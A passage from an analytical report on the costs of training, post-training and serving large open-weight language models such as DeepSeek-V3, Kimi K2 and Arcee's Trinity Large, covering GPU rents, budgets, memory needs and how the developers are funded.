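DeepSeek stated that the total excludes earlier research and trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries. Some of the excluded work was important to the result, such as DeepSeek's earlier testing of the attention and expert designs in DeepSeek-V2. Post-training was cheap partly because DeepSeek transferred reasoning skills from a model in its R1 series, and the table doesn't appear to include the cost of training that model.

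### The dispute over DeepSeek's spending

Many people read the figure as the whole cost of building the model. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek Debates*, called this wrong, and compared it to taking one line from a product's bill of materials as the price of the product. They published much larger estimates for the company:

- DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, including roughly 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. It shared them with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that had set it up.
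- The servers cost about $1.6 billion, and operating them about $944 million.
- Hardware spending over the company's history was well above $500 million. This seems to be a floor in which they had more confidence than in the $1.6 billion.

SemiAnalysis based its estimates on its own model of the chip market, not on company accounts, so they could be far off. They also cover the entire chip fleet, while the $5.576 million covers only the final V3 training run. It would be equally misleading to treat either figure as the full cost of V3. DeepSeek and High-Flyer also used the chips for trading, research and serving customers, and the V3 run occupied about 4% of them for less than two months.

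If the operating cost covers about four years, then by these estimates servers and operation together cost $51,000 per chip, or $1.45 per hour of continuous use. No company keeps its chips in use all the time, so the assumed rent of $2 per hour is reasonable for early 2025.

Patel and colleagues make a stronger case about research costs. They report that DeepSeek's method of compressing the attention memory took a team several months to develop and required GPU-hours for testing. They estimate that DeepSeek has about 150 staff, and the company allegedly offered some candidates more than $1.3 million. Even at an average of $200,000, a year of salaries would be $30 million, over five times the model's official cost.

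The $5.576 million is therefore useful for comparing DeepSeek's training recipe with others, but a new company that budgeted only that amount would spend it all long before its final training run.

### Four designs at one price

To compare designs fairly, we assume every chip sustains $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful FLOPs per second and rents for $2 an hour. One GPU-hour then provides $1.44 \times 10^{18}$ FLOPs, and $10^{24}$ FLOPs cost about $1.4 million.

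| Design | Compute (FLOPs) | GPU-hours | Cost of the final run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 500 billion parameters, 10 trillion tokens | $3 \times 10^{25}$ | 20.8 million | $42 million |
| Dense, 1 trillion parameters, 20 trillion tokens | $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ | 83.3 million | $167 million |
| Sparse, about 500 billion parameters (A.X K1's budget) | $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ | 1.7 million | $3.5 million |
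| Sparse, 1 trillion parameters (Kimi K2) | $3 \times 10^{24}$ | 2.1 million | $4.2 million |

Doubling the total size of the dense model quadruples the training cost. The larger sparse model is also twice the size of the smaller one, but it costs only 20% more to train because both use about 33 billion parameters per token.

*Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists the GPU-hours used to train several open models. The dense Apertus-70B took about 6 million H200 GPU-hours to train on roughly 15 trillion tokens. DeepSeek-V3 has almost ten times as many parameters and was trained on about as many tokens, but took less than half as many GPU-hours.

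### Rents in late 2026

A team would have trouble renting chips at $2 an hour today. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) gives early September prices from the trading platform Ornn of $3.28 an hour for an H100, $4.56 for an H200 and $6.75 for a B200. The H100 price had risen 22% in a month because companies that couldn't get newer chips were renting older ones.

*H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that an index of completed H100 rentals stood at $2.74 an hour by mid-October, while the median advertised price was $3.53. The two measures cover different providers and dates, but a budget based on advertised prices could be too high. DeepSeek-V3's 2.788 million GPU-hours would cost $7.6 million at $2.74 and $9.8 million at $3.53.

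Newer chips have become much more expensive to rent. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives $9.52 for a B200 and $10.85 for a B300 on November 28. It's hard to tell where prices will go. 中财网's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026) reports that Ornn's B200 price rose from $6.38 to $8.92 in three months, while SemiAnalysis recorded only a mild increase. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply.

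These prices are mostly for short rentals. A team that needs thousands of chips for months would probably negotiate a contract at a lower rate, and few such contracts are public.

### The same designs at current rents and speeds

The next table reprices the four designs. For H100s, it uses Meta's speed of about $4 \times 10^{14}$ for the dense models and DeepSeek-V3's $3.4 \times 10^{14}$ for the sparse ones. For B200s, it uses an assumed $9 \times 10^{14}$ for the dense models, which is 40% of the 16-bit peak, and A.X K2's $5.2 \times 10^{14}$ for the sparse ones. The last row combines Nvidia's best result for DeepSeek-V3, $1.648 \times 10^{15}$, with the rental price of a B300, although Nvidia got that result on GB300 racks, which may well cost more to rent.

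| Chip and rent | Dense 500B | Dense 1T | Sparse 500B | Sparse 1T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 at $2.74 | $57 million | $228 million | $5.6 million | $6.7 million |
| B200 at $9.52 | $88 million | $353 million | $12.7 million | $15.3 million |
| B300 at $10.85, Nvidia's best speed | – | – | $4.6 million | $5.5 million |

At these rental prices, newer chips save time but not necessarily money. A B200 costs 3.5 times as much per hour as an H100, but A.X K2 trained only about 1.5 times as fast on a B200 as DeepSeek-V3 did on an H800. A team would need software close to Nvidia's best for the B200 to be cheaper.

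The cost advantage of sparsity also shrinks when the table uses realistic speeds. A dense trillion-parameter model takes 40 times as much compute to train as Kimi K2, but costs 23 times as much on B200s, because a GPU does less useful arithmetic per hour when training a sparse model, for the same hourly price.

Arcee AI's Trinity Large is an extreme case. Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026), in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, describe how they trained it on 2,048 B300s, with 13 billion active parameters and 17 trillion tokens. Pre-training took 33 days, so

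$$\frac{6 \times (13 \times 10^{9}) \times (17 \times 10^{12})}{2{,}048 \times 33 \times 86{,}400} \approx 2.3 \times 10^{14} \text{ FLOPs per second per chip}.$$

That is less than half of what SK Telecom got from B200s and about two thirds of what DeepSeek got from much older chips. Trinity's design probably explains part of the gap. Its layers pass along only 3,072 numbers per token, compared with 7,168 in A.X K2, so each matrix multiplication is smaller and overhead takes a larger share of the time. Arcee tried to limit the problem by using four large experts per token instead of eight smaller ones.

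The rest may be due to how new the hardware was. Chips kept failing until firmware updates reduced the faults. Early builds of the training software PyTorch didn't fully support the B300, and later ones ran slowly on it, so the engineers searched nightly builds for one that worked well. A further upgrade during the run made training about 5% faster.

Arcee still had a good reason to choose the B300. VentureBeat's *Arcee's U.S.-made open source Trinity Large and 10T checkpoint offer rare look* quotes Arcee's Lucas Atkins as estimating that the run would have taken two to three months on Hopper chips. At autumn 2026 rents, 2,048 H100s for that long would cost $8 million to $12 million, compared with about $17.6 million for the B300s. But Atkins expected competitors to have moved on to a new generation of models by then, which could have left Arcee's model worth little.

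### Buying or renting

A cloud company that buys a chip recovers its investment in about nine months at current rents, according to 中财网. At Ornn's price of $8.92 an hour for a B200, nine months of continuous rental brings in about $59,000.

As a rough rule, a team that plans only one run of this kind is better off renting, while buying makes sense for a company that can keep the chips busy for four years. Renting a B200 for the 70 days that A.X K2's training took costs $15,000 at $8.92 an hour, about a quarter of the investment needed to buy one. Over four years of steady use, a purchased chip costs about $1.70 an hour, plus whatever operating costs the nine-month estimate leaves out. At that rate, A.X K2's 860,000 GPU-hours would cost about $1.4 million, compared with $7.7 million at the rental price.

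The buyer takes the risk that chips lose their value sooner than expected. The investor Michael Burry argued in 2025 that large technology companies were writing their chips off too slowly and so overstating their profits. The H100 came out in 2022 and its rental price was still rising this September, which is evidence against a rapid loss of value. However, a surplus of newer chips could quickly push prices down.

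### What Arcee's $20 million paid for

Few developers publish a total cost that includes more than the final training run. Arcee AI is an exception. It spent $20 million on compute, salaries, data, storage and operations for four models over six months, including the 400-billion-parameter *Trinity Large*. The Decoder reports that the $20 million was about half of the venture capital Arcee had raised.

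Trinity Large's pre-training took 1.62 million GPU-hours. Arcee hasn't said what it paid for them. At a guessed price of $4 an hour, they would have cost $6.5 million, about a third of the $20 million total. At the late November price of $10.85, they would have cost about $17.6 million.

Part of the remaining money went into smaller models. Arcee trained Trinity Nano and Trinity Mini on 10 trillion tokens each, partly to test the data, the architecture and the software before the large run. With 1 billion and 3 billion active parameters, they took

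$$6 \times (1 + 3) \times 10^{9} \times 10^{13} = 2.4 \times 10^{23} \text{ FLOPs},$$

or 18% of Trinity Large's compute. Marin's test models for its 535-billion-parameter run took only about 1%. The comparison is a little unfair to Arcee, which released both small models as products, while Marin could also learn from two large MoE runs it had already finished.

Failed attempts are harder to plan for. The first runs of Trinity Large had unstable routing, and Arcee changed the load balancing and increased the number of initial dense layers from three to six before training stabilized. DeepSeek, by contrast, never had to return to an earlier checkpoint while training V3.

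At the reference price of $2, a training run that fails beyond repair halfway through wastes about $2 million for a sparse trillion-parameter model and about $83 million for a dense one. A startup might survive the $2 million loss, which is probably one reason small developers are willing to try trillion-parameter models.

### Data and staff

Data was a small part of the total cost when developers mainly filtered free web pages, but rewriting the text makes it a larger one. DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion tokens for Trinity Large, about 6.5 trillion of them rewritten web text.

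The sizes of DatologyAI's rewriting models aren't public, but it's possible to get a rough idea of the cost. Suppose that it used a model with 12 billion parameters, like the one Nvidia used for Nemotron-CC. Writing 8 trillion tokens takes

$$2 \times (12 \times 10^{9}) \times (8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 1.9 \times 10^{23} \text{ FLOPs}.$$

This would take 1.3 million H100 hours at a tenth of the reference training speed, which allows for the inefficiency of generating text. Including the time to read a similar amount of source text, the cost would be about $4 million at $2.74 an hour, more than half the cost of Kimi K2's final run on the same chips. A smaller rewriting model would reduce the cost in proportion to its size. Producing the 1.9 trillion rewritten tokens in Nemotron-CC would cost about $1 million under the same assumptions.

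A team can spread the cost of building a dataset over several models. It can also use a published dataset for almost nothing, though its competitors can use it too.

Staff costs vary even more. Ten people worked full-time on Marin's 535-billion-parameter model. Sirovatka and colleagues list 23 people from Arcee and its partner Prime Intellect, as well as a team at DatologyAI. If each of the 23 cost $300,000 a year and worked on the project for six months, they would cost about $3.5 million, roughly a sixth of Arcee's total. These small teams relied on published research and open-source software that others had paid for. A company that develops its own architecture, as DeepSeek did, needs far more people.

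### Why post-training takes a growing share

DeepSeek-V3's post-training took 5,000 GPU-hours, less than 0.2% of the total. Later models that learned to reason through reinforcement learning needed much more. The Chinese company MiniMax ran the reinforcement learning for MiniMax-M1, a model with 456 billion parameters, on 512 H800s for three weeks:

$$512 \times 21 \times 24 = 258{,}048 \text{ GPU-hours}.$$

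*Buy versus Build an LLM* puts the cost of MiniMax's reinforcement learning at $0.53 million. This stage took more than 50 times as many GPU-hours as DeepSeek-V3's post-training. Before it, MiniMax had continued pre-training an earlier model on another 7.5 trillion tokens. With 46 billion active parameters and DeepSeek-V3's training speed, that pre-training would have taken about 1.7 million GPU-hours, so reinforcement learning added roughly 15% to the GPU-hours.

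Reinforcement learning is slow because the model has to write every attempt before it can learn from it. Writing adds 2 FLOPs per active parameter to the 6 for training. If chips do arithmetic $r$ times more slowly when writing than when training, each token takes

$$\frac{6 + 2r}{6}$$

times as much chip time as a token in pre-training. With $r = 10$, that is 4.3 times as much. With $r = 50$, the gap that Sardana and colleagues assumed, it is almost 18 times, although a developer that generates thousands of attempts in parallel should do better than that. Many attempts also teach the model nothing. If it solves a task every time, or never, there is no difference between its attempts to learn from.

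Developers such as Moonshot AI, with Kimi K3.1 Pro, have kept extending post-training because it keeps improving their models. But Arcee AI post-trained its first release only lightly. According to Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-Preview*, instruction tuning used 20 billion tokens, about one for every 850 in pre-training. The company described this version as extremely young compared with models that its peers train with reinforcement learning for months.

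Six months on a cluster the size of MiniMax's would take 2.2 million GPU-hours, slightly more than the 2.1 million in the reference price for Kimi K2's entire pre-training. OpenAI may have used compute this way for its open-weight gpt-oss-120b. The model has only 5 billion active parameters but took 2.1 million H100 hours, enough to pre-train it on about 86 trillion tokens at DeepSeek-V3's chip speed. OpenAI probably used a good part of that time for something other than ordinary pre-training, but the total isn't broken down, and a low chip speed could also explain some of the hours.

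Reinforcement learning also needs its own data. For a coding task, the developer must supply a working software project, instructions, and tests that distinguish correct solutions from ones that only look correct. Feuer writes that very little good data of this kind is public. Other young companies have bought private datasets from brokers and hired large engineering teams to build their own training software, because the open-source tools are less mature than those at the leading labs. Sellers don't seem to publish prices, so the cost of these datasets may be the largest gap in any outside estimate. Marin instead used staff time to build its own tools and data.

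Starting from someone else's weights avoids most of these costs. Llama-SEA-LION-v3-70B-IT is a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, trained on another 200 billion tokens and fine-tuned for Southeast Asian languages. This took about 76,000 GPU-hours, which would cost roughly $150,000 at $2 an hour. Training Apertus-70B from scratch took almost 80 times as many GPU-hours.

### A bill for a sparse trillion-parameter model

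The table combines these items into a rough budget for a model like Kimi K2. It assumes that each H100 costs $2.74 an hour and each staff member costs $300,000 a year. The low estimate is for a small team that borrows a proven recipe, and the high estimate is for a team that wants a competitive reasoning model.

| Item | Low | High | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final pre-training run | $6.7 million | $6.7 million | Kimi K2's compute at DeepSeek-V3's speed |
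| Interruptions and repeated work | $0.1 million | $0.7 million | 1% or 10% of the final run |
| Test models | $0.1 million | $1.2 million | 1% of the final run, as at Marin, or 18%, as at Arcee |
| Rewritten data | $1.0 million | $4.0 million | 1.9 or 8 trillion tokens |
| Post-training compute | $0.7 million | $6.1 million | 512 chips for three weeks or six months |
| Staff | $3.0 million | $15.0 million | 10 or 50 people for a year |
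| Total | $11.6 million | $33.7 million | |

The final run makes up 58% of the low estimate and 20% of the high estimate. Arcee spent $20 million on four smaller models, which falls between the two estimates and suggests the range is at least plausible. Neither estimate includes a failed full-size run, licensed text or purchased reinforcement-learning tasks, and a team that had to invent its own architecture could easily exceed the high estimate.

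The final run alone for a dense trillion-parameter model would cost $228 million on the same chips. If that run failed beyond repair halfway through, the lost chip time would be worth more than three times the high estimate for the whole sparse project.

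## Serving the finished model

The finished model is a set of weights, and anyone who wants to use it needs enough chips to hold them. Serving takes far less memory than training, because it needs no gradients or optimizer averages. But the software has to keep every expert in fast memory, since the next token could go to any of them. Total parameters therefore determine the memory:

$$\text{bytes} = \text{total parameters} \times \frac{\text{bits per parameter}}{8}.$$

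The last three columns give the number of chips that can hold the weights alone.

| Model | Bits | Weights | H100 (80 GB) | H200 (141 GB) | B300 (288 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 billion parameters | 16 | 1,000 GB | 13 | 8 | 4 |
| | 8 | 500 GB | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| | 4 | 250 GB | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 trillion parameters | 16 | 2,000 GB | 25 | 15 | 7 |
| | 8 | 1,000 GB | 13 | 8 | 4 |
| | 4 | 500 GB | 7 | 4 | 2 |

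These numbers are the same for dense and sparse models. Only the computation per token depends on the active parameters, so Kimi K2 needs about a thirtieth as much as a dense model of its size.

Real files are somewhat larger than the sizes in the table, because 4-bit formats also store scaling factors and developers keep some parts in higher precision. *Hardware-Native Joint Sparse-Quantization for Trillion-Scale Mixture-of-Experts* (Lee, Lee and Alistarh, 2026) puts the 4-bit release of Kimi K2.5, a trillion-parameter successor to Kimi K2, at about 595 GB. For the next version, the *Kimi K2.6* deployment guide from vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving models, specifies one server with eight H200s. This leaves nearly half of the server's memory free for other data.

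### Why a sparse model needs many users

A model first processes the user's prompt, handling many tokens in parallel, which keeps the chips' arithmetic units busy. It then generates its answer one token at a time. For each new token, the chips have to fetch the weights from memory and do only two operations with each, so memory speed limits how fast the model can generate text. Batching lowers the cost per token by computing the next token for many users at once, so that one fetch serves all of them.

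With a dense model, 64 users cut the fetching per token to 1/64. A sparse model gains much less, because different users' tokens go to different experts. If each token uses $k$ of $E$ experts and the router spreads tokens evenly and independently, a batch of $B$ tokens needs a share

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{k}{E}\right)^{B}$$

of the experts in each layer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 6 of 384 experts per token, according to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro*. The dimensions listed there imply about 1.55 trillion expert parameters, or roughly 820 GB in 4 bits.

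| Tokens in the batch | Share of experts needed | Expert weights fetched per token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 12.8 GB |
| 64 | 63% | 8.2 GB |
| 256 | 98% | 3.2 GB |
| 4,096 | 100% | 0.2 GB |

Serving 64 users at once reduces weight fetching per token by only about a third. Reducing it to 1/64 requires processing about 4,000 tokens at once. A small office that runs V4-Pro for itself therefore pays for enough memory to hold a 1.6-trillion-parameter model but leaves most of the arithmetic capacity idle.

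Speculative decoding adds tokens to the batch without adding users. A small model predicts the next several tokens, and the large one checks them in a single pass. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) reports that this raised Kimi K3's speed for a single user from 118 to 370 tokens per second on 16 chips. The method works best on predictable text, and each pass yielded about 4.7 tokens in coding but 2.6 in creative writing.

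### The text cache

When a model generates a new token, its attention layers use the keys and values of all the tokens before it. Serving software stores these in the KV cache, which grows with the length of the text and takes up separate memory for each conversation.

The dimensions in codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* show how large it can get. With ordinary attention, Kimi K3 would store 49,152 bytes per token in each of its 93 layers. A conversation of one million tokens would then fill

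$$49{,}152 \times 93 \times 10^{6} \approx 4.6 \text{ terabytes},$$

about three times the size of the model itself. A compressed form of attention, which DeepSeek introduced, stores 1,152 bytes instead, for a total of 107 GB. Kimi K3 uses it in only 24 layers. The other 69 keep a summary of fixed size, which brings the cache down to about 28 GB. The summary takes up around 230 megabytes even for a short conversation, so the design saves memory only beyond about 2,900 tokens. DeepSeek-V4-Pro merges neighboring tokens in its cache instead. *DeepSeek-V4* puts its cache at one million tokens at a tenth of DeepSeek-V3.2's.

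The cache limits how many people can share a server. When Lee and colleagues ran Kimi K2.5 on eight B200s, the remaining memory could hold about 1.06 million tokens, enough for ten conversations of 100,000 tokens each. When the cache outgrows the chips' memory, the software can move parts of it to the server's ordinary memory and then to disk, as Chen, Choudhari and colleagues (2026) describe in *Kimi K3, The Manos, The Mythos, The Legendos*.

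Coding agents send the whole conversation again at every step, so software that keeps old caches can load the stored keys and values instead of recomputing them. Moonshot AI reports that over 90% of the input its service receives in coding work is already in the cache.

### Speed for each user and total output

A larger batch raises a chip's total output but makes each user wait longer for the next token. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B300* measured this tradeoff with recorded sessions of coding agents. Its costs assume $2.26 per chip-hour, which is SemiAnalysis' estimate for a very large company that owns its chips.

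| Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second per chip | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 87,616 | $0.007 |
| 50 | 71,955 | $0.009 |
| 100 | 8,337 | $0.075 |
| 200 | 4,418 | $0.14 |

Most of these tokens are cached input, which takes hardly any computation, so the table is a poor guide to the cost of generating new text. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B200* reports a cost of $0.30 per million tokens for ordinary chat on B200s, with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, at 50 tokens per second per user. That is more than 30 times the coding figure at the same speed.

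Racks with fast links between their chips can serve large batches with less slowdown for each user. If eight chips share V4-Pro's experts, each chip must read about 103 GB of expert weights per step when all the experts are busy. A B300 reads about 8 terabytes per second, so this takes 13 milliseconds and limits each user to 78 steps per second. With 64 chips, it takes 1.6 milliseconds. Spreading the experts over more chips creates a lot of traffic between them, which the fast links can carry.

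In one SemiAnalysis comparison, each chip in a 72-chip GB300 rack processed four times as many tokens as a B300 in an eight-chip server when each user received 90 tokens per second. At 220 tokens per second per user, it processed only 52% more. The size of the benefit is uncertain, though. At about 155 tokens per second per user, the rack processed 20,218 tokens per second per chip in this comparison but 6,914 at nearly the same speed in another SemiAnalysis comparison, slightly fewer than in an eight-chip B200 server. SemiAnalysis also warns that the figures for some setups count only some of the chips involved.

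### Shrinking a model after training

Developers now often quantize their models themselves before release, which means storing the weights in fewer bits. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 with 4-bit weights from the fine-tuning stage onward so that the model could adapt to the rounding. DeepSeek released V4-Pro with 4-bit experts.

Lee and colleagues compared several ways of making Kimi K2.5 smaller or faster. The scores are averages over six tests of general knowledge and reasoning, and the speeds are for generating text on eight B200s with 500 requests in progress.

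| Version | Bits per expert weight | Average score | Share of original score | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (4-bit weights) | 4.50 | 82.4 | 100% | 2,108 |
| 4-bit weights and activations (NVFP4) | 4.50 | 81.9 | 99.4% | about 7,600 |
| Half the experts removed | 2.25 | 80.8 | 98.0% | 3,190 |
| NVFP4 with half of each expert's weights removed | 2.75 | 79.2 | 96.1% | 8,983 |
| 2-bit weights | 2.13 | 77.7 | 94.2% | 3,811 |

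The original model already had 4-bit weights, so the 99.4% doesn't reflect the full loss in score from going from 16 bits to 4. Two Qwen models that started in 16 bits kept 98.4% and 98.8% of their scores in NVFP4. The larger one dropped from 85.1% to 78.9% on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, so a model can lose substantially on one test even when its average is good.

Removing half the experts did surprisingly little harm on these tests, but it probably harms difficult reasoning more. The version with half of each expert's weights removed kept 96.1% of its average score on the same tests, but its score fell from 95.7% to 84.7% on a set of competition mathematics problems and from 89.5% to 76.5% on graduate-level science questions. With a cruder method, the compressed model used all 65,536 tokens it was allowed on 88% of the competition problems, often because it was repeating itself. Lee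 and colleagues don't report these harder tests for the version with fewer experts, so a team should run its own before relying on a model compressed that way.

Distillation trains a smaller model on a larger one's output. In early 2025, DeepSeek fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on text generated by its 671-billion-parameter R1. The smaller model has about a twentieth of R1's parameters but scored only modestly lower. It solved 72.6% of the problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with R1's 79.8%, and answered 62.1% of graduate-level science questions correctly, compared with 71.5%.

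A newer small model may be a better choice than a compressed older one. In *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*, the hosting firm Doubleword describes the July model of that name, which has 284 billion parameters, as stronger than the April preview of V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion. It's not clear how much of the improvement came from distillation.

### Hosted prices

Most users never touch the weights and pay a hosting firm per token. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* lists these rates for V4-Pro, as of September 2026:

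| Per million tokens | Off-peak | Peak |
|---|---|---|
| Cached input | $0.022 | $0.044 |
| New input | $0.66 | $1.32 |
| Output | $1.98 | $3.96 |

Prices have changed a lot within months. DeepSeek cut the output price from $3.48 to $0.87 in May, according to Engadget's *DeepSeek permanently reduces the price of its flagship V4 model* (2026). In August it raised its prices, by up to 1,100% for cached input at peak hours, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (Aug. 14)* (2026).

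Because the weights are public, customers can buy access to the model from companies other than its developer. ModelIndex.ai's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 API Pricing & Speed* (2026) had 22 listings for the model in early October, with output prices from $1.48 to $4.95. Eight matched DeepSeek's peak rate of $3.96, so competition hadn't pushed prices down everywhere.

### When owning the hardware is cheaper

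No published study seems to give a break-even point for V4-Pro, but the chat benchmark allows a rough estimate. With eight input tokens for every output token and no caching, DeepSeek's prices average $0.81 per million tokens off-peak and $1.61 at peak. Judging by its other figures, SemiAnalysis assumed a price of about $1.70 per B200-hour to reach its $0.30 per million tokens. That works out to about 1.1 billion tokens a day for one server with eight B200s, if it performs as well as the benchmark's best setup, which may have used several servers.

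| One server with eight B200s | Yearly cost | Break-even against $0.81 | Break-even against $1.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owned, at $1.70 per chip-hour | $119,000 | 400 million tokens a day | 200 million tokens a day |
| Owned, plus one engineer at $300,000 | $419,000 | beyond its capacity | 710 million tokens a day |
| Rented, at $9.52 per chip-hour | $667,000 | beyond its capacity | beyond its capacity |

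At 9,000 tokens per exchange, 200 million tokens is about 22,000 exchanges a day. An office that is busy 40 hours a week uses a server at most 24% of the time, which barely reaches the lowest figure in the table and is far below the 65% needed to pay for an engineer too. The cheapest complete listing on ModelIndex.ai costs about $0.30 for the same mix, so even a fully loaded server would only break even against that host.

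Coding agents make self-hosting more attractive, because hosts charge much more for cached input than it costs to process. If 90% of the input is cached and 1% of all tokens are output, hosted V4-Pro would cost about $0.21 per million tokens at peak rates. Eight B300s rented at $10.85 an hour each would then break even at about 10 billion tokens a day, a fifth of the throughput SemiAnalysis measured at 50 tokens per second per user. This comparison is rough because the benchmark may use a different mix of tokens, but a large software company whose agents run all day could plausibly save money.

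### Who can run these models privately

A hospital, bank or university that can't send its data to a hosting firm can run a 4-bit model of 500 billion to one trillion parameters on a single server. Renting eight H200s at September's price of $4.56 per GPU-hour costs about $320,000 a year. A large organization with confidential data can afford that, though it is expensive if the model only answers occasional questions.

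Kimi K3 is much harder to host. Its files take up 1.56 terabytes, and vLLM's engineers write that the model barely fits on a server with eight B300s and needs at least 16 B200s. AMD has also run it on eight of its MI355X chips. The cloud company Hyperstack ran it on 32 older H100s for $64 an hour, or $561,000 a year. Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 linked chips because serving is more efficient when more chips share fast connections. At $10.85 an hour each, 64 B300s would cost about $6.1 million a year.

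A 2-bit version of Kimi K3 takes up 861 GB and would fit on eight H200s. However, Featherless' *How to Run Kimi K3 Locally* warns that this version is measurably worse at long chains of reasoning. For most organizations, a smaller model or a hosting firm makes more sense.

Public weights protect even customers who never download them. In September, DeepSeek announced that it would send all requests for V4-Pro to its newer V4.1 Flash, which it considers better, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek formally launches V4.1 Flash, routes V4 Pro requests to Flash* (2026). Because V4-Pro's weights are public, a company that had built and tested its product on the model could move to another host or, if it had the hardware, run the model itself. If the model had been closed, the company would have had to accept the change.

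## Who pays for models this large and why they release them

DeepSeek paid to train V4-Pro, but its customers can use the model through another host, which then collects their money. By the estimate above, a sparse trillion-parameter model costs roughly $12 million to $34 million to develop. Companies, governments and donors still pay for such models. Most hope to earn the money back from something other than the weights, and a few don't expect it back.

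### Chinese labs

Moonshot AI pays for its models mostly with investors' money. Fortune (2026) reports that it raised $2 billion in May. In July, according to *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026), it set out to raise another $1 billion to $2 billion and got $3.5 billion. (The headline is in Singapore dollars.)

| Month in 2026 | Money | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
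| May | $2 billion raised | over $20 billion |
| July | $3.5 billion raised | $35 billion |
| September | $3 billion or $5 billion sought from a Hong Kong listing | $50 billion, in a private round still under way |

Reports differ on the size of Moonshot AI's Hong Kong listing. China Money Network (2026), in *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise*, puts it at $3 billion, while *Moonshot's $5bn Hong Kong IPO and the gap in export controls* (Constantin, 2026) puts it at $5 billion. The company filed confidentially, so outsiders can't yet check its accounts.

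Moonshot AI's annual recurring revenue reached $300 million in June, up from $200 million in April, according to *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026). That is about $25 million a month, so the high estimate for a model like Kimi K2 equals about six weeks of revenue, though serving customers uses up much of that revenue. The $3.5 billion from July is about a hundred times the high estimate, so investors are evidently paying for years of research and chips to serve users, not for one training run.

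DeepSeek had a different patron. Until this year it relied entirely on the personal wealth of its founder, Liang Wenfeng, as Yang, Liu and Osawa (2026) report in *DeepSeek Closes Record $7 Billion-Plus Funding with Unusual Deal Structure*. In June it raised about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), and Liang was still the largest investor. TMTPost's *DeepSeek Completes Record $7.4 Billion First External Funding Round* (2026) lists the main contributions:

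| Investor | Billion yuan |
|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng | 20 |
| Tencent | 10 |
| CATL, a battery maker | 5 |
| JD.com, NetEase and IDG Capital | 3 each |
| National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund | 1 |

According to The Decoder, the outside investors have no votes and can't sell for five years, except for the state fund, which invested directly and kept its votes. Liang had told investors that he puts basic research ahead of short-term profit, and these terms make it hard for them to object if he keeps giving the weights away.

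DeepSeek's valuation became public because a luggage maker whose subsidiary had invested indirectly had to file a disclosure. Caixin's *DeepSeek Reaches $52 Billion Valuation in Round Backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026) takes the figure from that filing.

DeepSeek doubled the target for its second funding round to about 100 billion yuan, mainly for computing power, according to a report cited in Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026). The article also says that DeepSeek is building a large data center in Inner Mongolia. DeepSeek had published no details by November 20, but Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* reports that registration records list China Mobile and China Telecom among the investors.

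Zhipu, which trades as Z.ai, went public in Hong Kong in January 2026 and released GLM-5, a 744-billion-parameter model, the following month. Its listing documents show that in 2024 it spent about 2.2 billion yuan on research and development and had revenue of about 312 million yuan. Investors have valued the company highly, but the valuation has fluctuated. Dina (2026), in *Moonshot AI seeks $30bn valuation, 7x jump in six months*, put its market value at $80 billion in June, and by September it was $66 billion.

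Alibaba can fund Qwen from its other businesses. In February 2025 it committed 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years to cloud and AI infrastructure, only part of which is for training Qwen. It has also invested in Moonshot AI, so it helps pay for two competing families of open-weight models.

### American chip and cloud companies

Nvidia trained Nemotron 3 Ultra on 20 trillion tokens with 55 billion active parameters, which comes to $6.6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOPs. At the speed SK Telecom got from its B200s, that would take about 3.5 million GPU-hours and cost $34 million at late November's rental price. Nvidia makes the chips and trained mostly in 4-bit precision, so its real cost was probably much lower.

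Nvidia has an obvious reason to spend this money, because it sells chips to whoever runs an open-weight model, even if a competitor's customers use the model. *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) reports that Nvidia also paid nearly $13 billion in September for Hugging Face, where most developers publish their weights. That is almost 400 times the high cost estimate for a sparse trillion-parameter project.

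Amazon is in a similar position with Ergo. Customers who run the model on Amazon's cloud pay for the computing whether or not they pay for the model. Amazon doesn't seem to have published the cost of training Ergo.

In 2024, Mark Zuckerberg justified releasing Llama by arguing that selling access to models wasn't Meta's business and that open models would keep the company from depending on a competitor's platform. Meta has since become less open, and launched Muse Spark in April 2026 without publishing the weights. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b under a permissive license in August 2025 but kept its strongest models closed. Neither company seems to offer an open-weight model of 500 billion to one trillion parameters. US labs may be becoming more open again, since Mozilla wrote in September that a major US lab, which it didn't name, had returned to open weights within the previous six weeks.

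### Startups outside China

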